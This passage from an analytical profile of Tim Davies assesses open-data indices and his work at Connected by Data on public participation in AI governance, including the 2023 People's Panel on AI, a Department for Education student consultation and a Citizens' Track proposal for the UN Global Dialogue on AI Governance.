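An open dataset may also fail to answer the questions people have. Only 29% of the open vaccination datasets had figures broken down by disability, so most could not show whether disabled people were being left behind. Many governments reported their emissions to the United Nations without giving their own citizens access to the data.

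The use of land data hardly matched its openness, and more countries had examples of people using land data than had fully open data. In Paraguay, the environmental group IDEA obtained ownership records through information requests, combined them with satellite images and licences to detect illegal deforestation, and filed an official complaint. The country researcher credited this to the group rather than to the availability of the data.

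Davies and Fumega also claimed that well-drafted rules deliver better data. They compared rules with results in 763 combinations of country and dataset. The data was unavailable in 75% of cases where no rule required anyone to collect or publish it, and in 27% of cases where rules required publication. They recognised that countries with more skills and stronger institutions tend to have both better rules and better data. The comparison therefore cannot show how much a new law would achieve in a country without that capacity.

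### Weak evidence on use

To assess use and impact, the researchers looked for cases where data was used to improve procurement, expose government failures, influence land policy or check companies' backgrounds. They found 247 examples out of a possible 436. Most were isolated, such as a single campaign by one organisation, and just over half of the 247 had at least some evidence of an effect.

Strong evidence of impact was twice as common for procurement analysis as for political integrity. Davies and Fumega thought this was because exposing wrongdoing achieves little where officials can ignore it. His research network had pointed to the same obstacle in 2014.

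Like the Open Data Barometer's impact scores, these results depend on how much evidence people have published. Asking about four specific uses of data makes the search more consistent, but it leaves out all other uses. The team gave this pillar a low weight and advised caution when comparing countries.

The expert surveys had other problems too. The team dropped a question on languages from the scoring because the answers were unreliable. Some researchers who could not find rules on data sharing counted provisions in data-protection laws instead, which probably inflated the total slightly. Researchers could also miss training that governments had not documented publicly. Regional and global reviewers checked the answers, but Davies and Fumega accepted that errors might remain and invited readers to challenge them.

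A more basic gap is that the index records whether a country has data-protection laws, but not how well those laws protect people from companies that misuse data. This is a serious omission for a project about data and the public good, though its authors acknowledged it and explained that a country-level survey could not easily measure such harms.

Others have used the results and continued the project. Access Info Europe's *The State of Data for the Public Good in Europe* (2022) used them to show that 21 European countries averaged only 51 out of 100, despite the region's lead in open data. The Global Data Barometer's *2nd Edition Report* came out in May 2025. The report's published summary mentions governance, availability and capabilities, but not use.

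## Public participation in data and AI at Connected by Data

Tennison's campaign, Connected by Data, began in 2022. Davies joined as research director. By autumn 2023 he was leading the People's Panel on AI, a group of ordinary people who followed a government summit. By March 2024 he had his current title, Research and Practice Director.

The campaign argues that data and AI affect people in groups, as tenants, patients, workers or students, and that those groups should have a say in how organisations use data and AI. Connected by Data's *Annual Report 2025–26* lists three ways to achieve this: changing how people talk about data, helping organisations to involve the public, and recommending policies that support both.

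In *Let's give people power over AI*, an essay for the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, Tennison and Davies argued that the people a technology affects, rather than the firms that sell or install it, have the moral authority to decide how it is used. They also thought the right decision depends on the place. Residents might accept software that sends police patrols to streets with many burglaries, but reject it if it leads to more stop-and-search in neighbourhoods with large ethnic minority communities.

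The example helps to explain why Davies moved on from open data. Publishing the data behind such software would let residents check where patrols go, but would not give them a say in whether the police should use the software. In 2010, he had asked who gains and loses power when a government releases data. His staff biography describes his whole career as a search for collective responses to shared problems, so he seems to have changed his methods more than his beliefs.

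### The People's Panel on AI

In November 2023 the UK government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, which focused on the risks of the most advanced systems. The AI Fringe, a separate series of public events that week, covered a wider range of issues. Connected by Data set up the People's Panel in six weeks to follow both.

Davies led the project, wrote most of the daily bulletins and collected responses to the panel's findings. The facilitation firm Hopkins Van Mil ran the deliberation, a structured discussion in which people learn about an issue, hear different views and then form recommendations. The Sortition Foundation recruited the members. Mozilla was the main funder.

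Sortition means choosing participants by lottery, usually with some balancing so that the group resembles the wider population. Davies explained in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 1* that the foundation wrote to people on an opt-in list and over 490 expressed interest. The foundation then drew 12 of them at random, balanced by characteristics such as gender, age, ethnicity, region and experience of AI. The members came from across England and were aged 22 to 70.

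They first met in a two-hour Zoom call the week before the summit. Some had used ChatGPT to plan holidays, while others had never used an AI tool. When the organisers asked for one word on how they felt about AI, the answers included "curious", "frightened" and "potential".

The members then spent four days in London, where they attended Fringe sessions, questioned experts, tried AI tools and watched the summit's livestream. They discovered, for example, that ChatGPT could not give that day's weather because its training data ended earlier. Tennison and Davies reported that fear was the main emotion at first and that people became more hopeful as they learned what the systems could not do.

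Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 4* (2023) describes the third day. The panel listened to Fringe sessions on the future of work, watched the summit's working groups report their conclusions, and talked with four experts, one from the science and technology department, about the roles of government, industry and others. After a session on protecting democratic institutions, members wrote a "postcard from the future" about life in 2028 if AI went well. They imagined better cancer research, less time in front of screens and support for people who had lost their jobs.

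On the last morning they agreed seven recommendations, which they presented that afternoon to an audience from industry, government, universities and civil society. Davies published them in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (2023). In summary, the panel wanted:

1. a global governing body for AI that includes citizens and the global south;
2. a UK system in which experts supply evidence and citizens take part in the decisions;
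3. efforts to raise awareness of AI in schools, homes, workplaces and communities;
4. training for people whose work changes, perhaps from a fund that employers pay into;
5. a continuing national conversation about AI, with the panel kept in being;
6. collaboration on a vision of life in which AI serves human needs;
7. openness from everyone involved, for example through a "black box" recorder for AI models, whose contents developers would share when something went wrong.

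According to Davies in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 6* (2023), members also set some red lines. They did not want AI to replace judges or jurors, or to increase inequality. They thought the summit and the Fringe had neglected climate change, existing harms from social media and the power of technologists. They also addressed the summit's own agenda, asking for practical safety systems in case AI became a weapon of mass destruction.

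### How far the panel's results go

The organisers hoped to show that public deliberation could keep pace with technology, and they largely succeeded in showing that this was feasible. Henrietta Hopkins, the lead facilitator, had worried that six weeks was too short to run the process properly, but decided afterwards that it had been enough. Connected by Data said the process accounted for a small share of the whole event's cost, but did not give a figure.

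The panel is much weaker evidence of what the public thinks. Each of its 12 members makes up more than 8% of the total, so it can't be used to estimate how many people would support a training fund paid for by employers. The volunteers had also signed up to a list of potential participants before they heard about this project, and balancing the group by age or region does not correct for an unusual willingness to take part. Davies and Cranston had much the same problem with their 2008 survey of youth workers. Including people who knew nothing about AI did at least avoid a panel of enthusiasts.

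Twelve people joined the first call, but Davies thanked only 11 by name in the bulletin that presented the recommendations, and later accounts describe a panel of 11. Losing one person mattered more than it would in a national survey because it removed a twelfth of the group and upset a carefully balanced sample.

The organisers' influence is harder to assess. Three of the seven recommendations call for citizens to be involved in governing AI, which is what Connected by Data campaigns for. The panel was asked, among other tasks, to imagine how people might take part in future decisions, so recommendations on that subject were likely. The members may well have been sincere, but a different organiser asking other questions might have heard more about jobs or schools.

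The panel has documented effects on events, research and campaigning, but not on government policy. At the presentation, Antony Walker, deputy head of the trade body TechUK, said debates on AI had included plenty from technologists and politicians but not enough from the public. Two panel members opened TechUK's Digital Ethics Summit that December. A joint report from the AI Fringe cited the panel's recommendation on citizens in UK governance, though Connected by Data was on the report's editorial team.

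Members also kept meeting monthly on Zoom, which the organisers had not planned. In *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 7* (2024), Connected by Data committed staff time to these meetings until the end of March and asked the organisers of future summits to include a similar review by the public.

The panel inspired an advisory group of members of the public for the research project Public Voices in AI. The University of Sheffield's *Improving AI is reliant on evidence that includes people's experiences and opinions* credits the panel's advice for the decision to publish some findings as an online comic. Susan Oman, a Sheffield academic, also traced a "clear line" from the panel to Let's Talk AI, a national awareness campaign that began in 2026. She was well placed to know, but she also works closely with Davies.

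### Objections to public panels

During the week, someone told the panel that ordinary citizens cannot understand AI. Davies answered in *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that people with no particular experience of AI governance had produced nuanced recommendations in only four days. Connected by Data added that people may not follow how programmers write an algorithm, but they soon see how it could affect their jobs, families and neighbours.

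This is convincing for questions of value, such as whether a machine should replace a judge, but less so for questions such as which tests a developer should run before releasing a model. A panel could say how much risk is acceptable, but it would need experts to measure the risk. The panel's second recommendation divides the work in roughly this way. Connected by Data also suggested that the objection often comes from people who might have to give up power. That may be true, but their objection could still be right.

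Another objection is that AI is a global technology that needs global rules, and a dozen people in London can add little to them. Tennison and Davies replied that many important decisions are local, because a hospital or school has to choose what to adopt and how. They distrusted attempts to involve everyone at once online, which they thought would be shallow and require digital skills that most people lack. They preferred many smaller discussions through existing organisations such as unions, school governing boards and patient groups. This works for decisions that a school or hospital can make, but leaves out what happens inside the companies that develop the models.

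Davies also uses surveys, which reach far more people than panels do and can show how common a view is. In his submission to the UN, he cited a KPMG survey of 42 countries in which 70% of people thought AI regulation was necessary. A panel can show what people conclude after hearing evidence and arguing about it. The panel's results would be more persuasive if a larger survey had then tested its recommendations.

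A more practical criticism is that officials can praise a panel and then ignore it. Tech Policy Press's *Toward Representative AI Governance* makes this point about early public-input projects, many of which were treated as "nice to have" and kept separate from decisions. The criticism applies to the People's Panel because it had no formal connection to the summit. Davies's next large consultation had a government department as a partner from the start.

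### Students and the education department's AI standards

In July 2025 Connected by Data held a workshop with the Department for Education in England on how schools and colleges could discuss their use of AI. That led to "Generative AI in Education: Have Your Say" in the autumn, which the department partly funded. The team gave teachers a "workshop in a box" to use with their own students, instead of bringing a few people to London. Over six weeks, more than 1,000 students in 23 settings discussed generative AI, voted on statements and made creative work about their views. Some had additional educational needs. Davies picked out their concern that AI should not weaken relationships between students and teachers.

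The department published updated product safety standards on 19 January 2026, for companies that develop classroom AI and schools that choose between products. The next day Davies wrote on the Connected by Data website that many of the updates reflected the students' discussions. The annual report makes the stronger claim that the results "directly shaped" the standards.

The best support for this comes from Fay Skevington, the department's head of AI alignment for education, who said the students' views had directly informed the standards. The education secretary also mentioned the project in her speech at the launch. An official's account is better evidence than the organisers' own, but the department had helped pay for the work and had reason to present it as a success.

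Neither Skevington nor Davies named a requirement that officials had added or changed because of the students. Students and officials could have reached the same conclusions independently, especially on a point as widely accepted as the importance of teachers. Comparing the drafts from before and after the consultation would settle the question. The students probably had some influence, but it is unclear how much.

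A fellow and an associate of Connected by Data evaluated the project and found that the students' views had reached a wide audience, though this does not show that those views changed any decisions. Denbigh High School provides more direct evidence of influence. Its director of technology for learning said the discussions had affected how the school used AI. This fits Davies's view that local decisions are the easiest for participants to influence.

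His work on AI literacy had less effect. In summer 2025 Connected by Data coordinated an open letter, with over 70 signatories, in response to a government skills drive that focused on the economy. The letter called for "critical" AI literacy for all citizens, which for Davies includes being able to decide whether to use AI, as well as how. A minister replied in August, and Connected by Data's *Response to Open Letter on Prioritising AI Literacy for All Citizens* (2025) quotes her promise that officials would arrange a meeting. In early 2026 the government launched an AI Skills Hub without involving community groups, and over 100 people signed a second letter. The annual report records no reply to it. The contrast with the student project suggests that such work is more effective when a department has already asked for advice.

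### From one panel to a Citizens' Track

Davies had meanwhile been working on how to involve citizens in global decisions. He co-wrote the 2024 paper *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence*, which set out five approaches. In *The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Must Give Citizens a Real Seat*, Davies and Colom (2025) named several of them, including online tools that gather views from many people, local discussions that feed into a global process, a citizens' review of a summit like the one in 2023, and citizen rapporteurs who sit in on the meetings. They noted that technology companies had begun to run their own public dialogues, which could bring in money but risked co-option.

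Connected by Data also helped to organise the Participatory AI Research and Practice Symposium (PAIRS), which was first held in Paris. The second edition took place online and in New Delhi in February 2026, alongside India's AI summit, and presented over 90 studies and projects to more than 250 people. Only 27 people completed an evaluation form, and 92% of them had found ideas they could use in their work. At the summit, speakers in the British pavilion played the voices of students from a school in Luton for a few minutes. Davies was delighted, although a few minutes in an exhibition hall also shows how small a part the public has in such events.

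The Citizens' Track is meant to make that room permanent. Davies wrote the white paper with Octavia Field Reid, Susan Oman and Rich Wilson, and they published it on 6 July 2026. The University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026) describes three parts:

- **Community assemblies** are local discussions in which people learn about AI and form views on it. Organisers can adapt them to local customs and languages.
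- **Engagement within global forums** means that bodies such as the UN commit themselves to hearing from the public and responding.
- **Docking points** join the two. A docking point is a fixed place in an official process for the public's conclusions, such as a chance to comment before officials set the agenda, or a slot in the main meeting.

If the UN asked how schools should use AI, assemblies in many countries could discuss the question. A support team could combine their answers, and a representative could present them in a session reserved for that purpose. Officials would then report back on what they had done with the advice, a step the 2023 panel lacked.

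The model for this comes from climate policy. A recent global assembly, linked to the COP30 climate conference in Brazil, brought together 100 people chosen by lottery for over 40 hours of learning. Community assemblies would be cheaper and could involve many more people, but unless they all recruited participants the same way, it would be hard to know whom their combined results represent.

For evidence, the white paper draws on a new case book of more than 80 projects, with over 200,000 participants from more than 95 countries. The case book establishes that public participation in AI is already widespread. Its totals do not show how often participation changed a decision. (Davies built the website with an AI coding agent, which he admitted made him slightly uncomfortable.)

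In his summary in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Davies also claims that inclusive participation "cuts through geopolitical and corporate gridlock". This is the summary's hardest claim to accept, because a docking point guarantees citizens a hearing but does not oblige a government or company to act.

### Geneva and after

The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It drew more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) quotes António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, as saying that it gave every country "a seat at the table". However, CADE's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* records that nobody could attend solely in a personal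 capacity.

The Citizens' Track ran alongside the Dialogue's main programme. Davies launched the white paper at a breakfast side event, and the case book was the centrepiece of a stand at a technology exhibition. On 8 July, the day after the Dialogue ended, he and his partners held a workshop at the UN's Geneva headquarters. It was part of a day-long meeting of 180 people, including 19 government representatives, according to Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026). Participants discussed how to fund assemblies locally and adapt them to different cultures. The organisers set a goal of hundreds of assemblies that would feed into the next Dialogue and the 2027 AI summit in Geneva.

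Other assessments of the Dialogue partly support Davies's case. In Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five civil-society coalitions complained that women and Indigenous Peoples were underrepresented and that there were few chances to engage directly with governments. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) reports that the meeting produced a proposal for a "Dialogue of Dialogues" to link existing initiatives. Davies had already suggested in his submission that a Citizens' Track could form part of one, so the proposal gives him an opening, but it doesn't yet provide a way for the Track to connect.

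Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, were more sceptical of dialogue itself. They pointed out that the UN cannot enforce the Dialogue's conclusions, that the United States stayed outside it or on its margins, and that researchers and affected communities had already documented many of the harms. They thought the main problem now was turning that knowledge into action, not opening more channels for conversation. A Citizens' Track could easily become another such channel. But Aneja and Gupta also wanted formal ways for evidence from affected communities to shape the Dialogue's priorities, which is close to what Davies means by a docking point.

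Connected by Data's *tim weeknotes* (2026) shows that at the end of July Davies was planning a small delivery unit to build the track and looking for an organisation to host it. He was also considering a multilingual data standard for describing public discussions and their results, which would draw on his earlier work on contracts and grants. The next steps had no dedicated budget. The second Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, two months after Connected by Data is due to close. The organisation's founders always intended it as a five-year campaign, according to its *Data and AI public engagement* (2026).
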